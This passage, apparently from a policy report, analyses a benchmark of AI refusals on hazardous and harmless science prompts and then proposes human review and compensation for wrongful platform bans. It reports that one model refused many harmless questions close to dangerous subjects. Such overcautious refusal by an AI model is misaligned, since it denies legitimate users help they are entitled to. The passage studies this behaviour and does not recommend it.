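The results suggest that models could separate prompts they should refuse from those they should answer more precisely than some do now. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the prompts in the top two levels, more than any other model, but answered only 76.3% of those that everyone should be able to ask, while most models answered over 98%. Sonnet's wrongful refusals were concentrated on harmless questions close to dangerous subjects, so a general biology student would encounter them less often than the 76.3% figure implies. Anthropic's models were more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

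A model can become stricter without much effect on legitimate users. When Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of hazardous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, its answer rate on permitted prompts changed by no more than about two percentage points. Its refusal rate is still well below Sonnet's, though, and the last few hazardous prompts may be the hardest to separate from harmless ones. A single hazardous topic, which the researchers don't name, accounted for more than 40% of the prompts that the four strictest models wrongly answered. A targeted rule for that topic would improve safety more than broadening the whole filter.

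The benchmark can overstate how well a strict model performs, because it counts every refusal in the top two levels as correct. The researchers think a verified scientist should be able to ask over a third of those prompts. They tested only single questions, with no attempts to trick the models. Several AI companies helped fund the benchmark but had no say in its content or analysis.

### Reviewing and paying for mistakes

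A person should decide before a platform takes any action that is hard to reverse. In the scheme that Clymer and colleagues describe, a user who keeps making suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning and then a ban, and a person reviews the case only before a report to the authorities. Anthropic was more cautious with *Clio* and didn't automatically ban users whose conversations fell into a suspicious group, since some innocent users would have been in the same group.

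Spending 15 minutes reviewing each of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 would have kept about 3,000 reviewers busy full-time. A company could instead review only the cases where a mistake would do the most damage. Suppose a review costs $10 and catches half of the wrongful bans. If a wrongful ban costs the user $200, reviewing bans is worth the expense when more than 10% of them are wrong. If the user would lose $5,000 worth of work, the threshold falls to 0.4%. The company should choose which bans to review based on what the user stands to lose and how serious the accusation is, because even a free account can hold years of research.

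While a review is pending, the company can block risky requests and leave the rest of the account open, or at least let the user export their data, as Anthropic usually does. A mistaken flag then does much less harm while the user waits.

Compensation would shift some of the losses from users to the company. The company could automatically refund API requests that its filter wrongly blocked, return unused subscription fees, and pay a fixed sum for each ban it reverses. At $100 a ban, Anthropic's 42,000 reversals in the first half of 2026 would have cost $4.2 million. A $100 payment wouldn't cover a lost client or a ruined research project, but a fixed sum would be simple, and users wouldn't have to prove their losses.

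If a company had to pay for each ban it reversed, it could save money by rejecting more appeals. An outside auditor could instead estimate from a random sample how many bans were wrongful, and the company could pay into a fund based on that estimate. It would then save money only by making fewer mistakes. But if the company paid for wrongful bans and not for missed fraud, it would have a reason to stop looking for fraud. The auditor would also need to test how much misuse gets through, and the company would have to pay for that misuse too.
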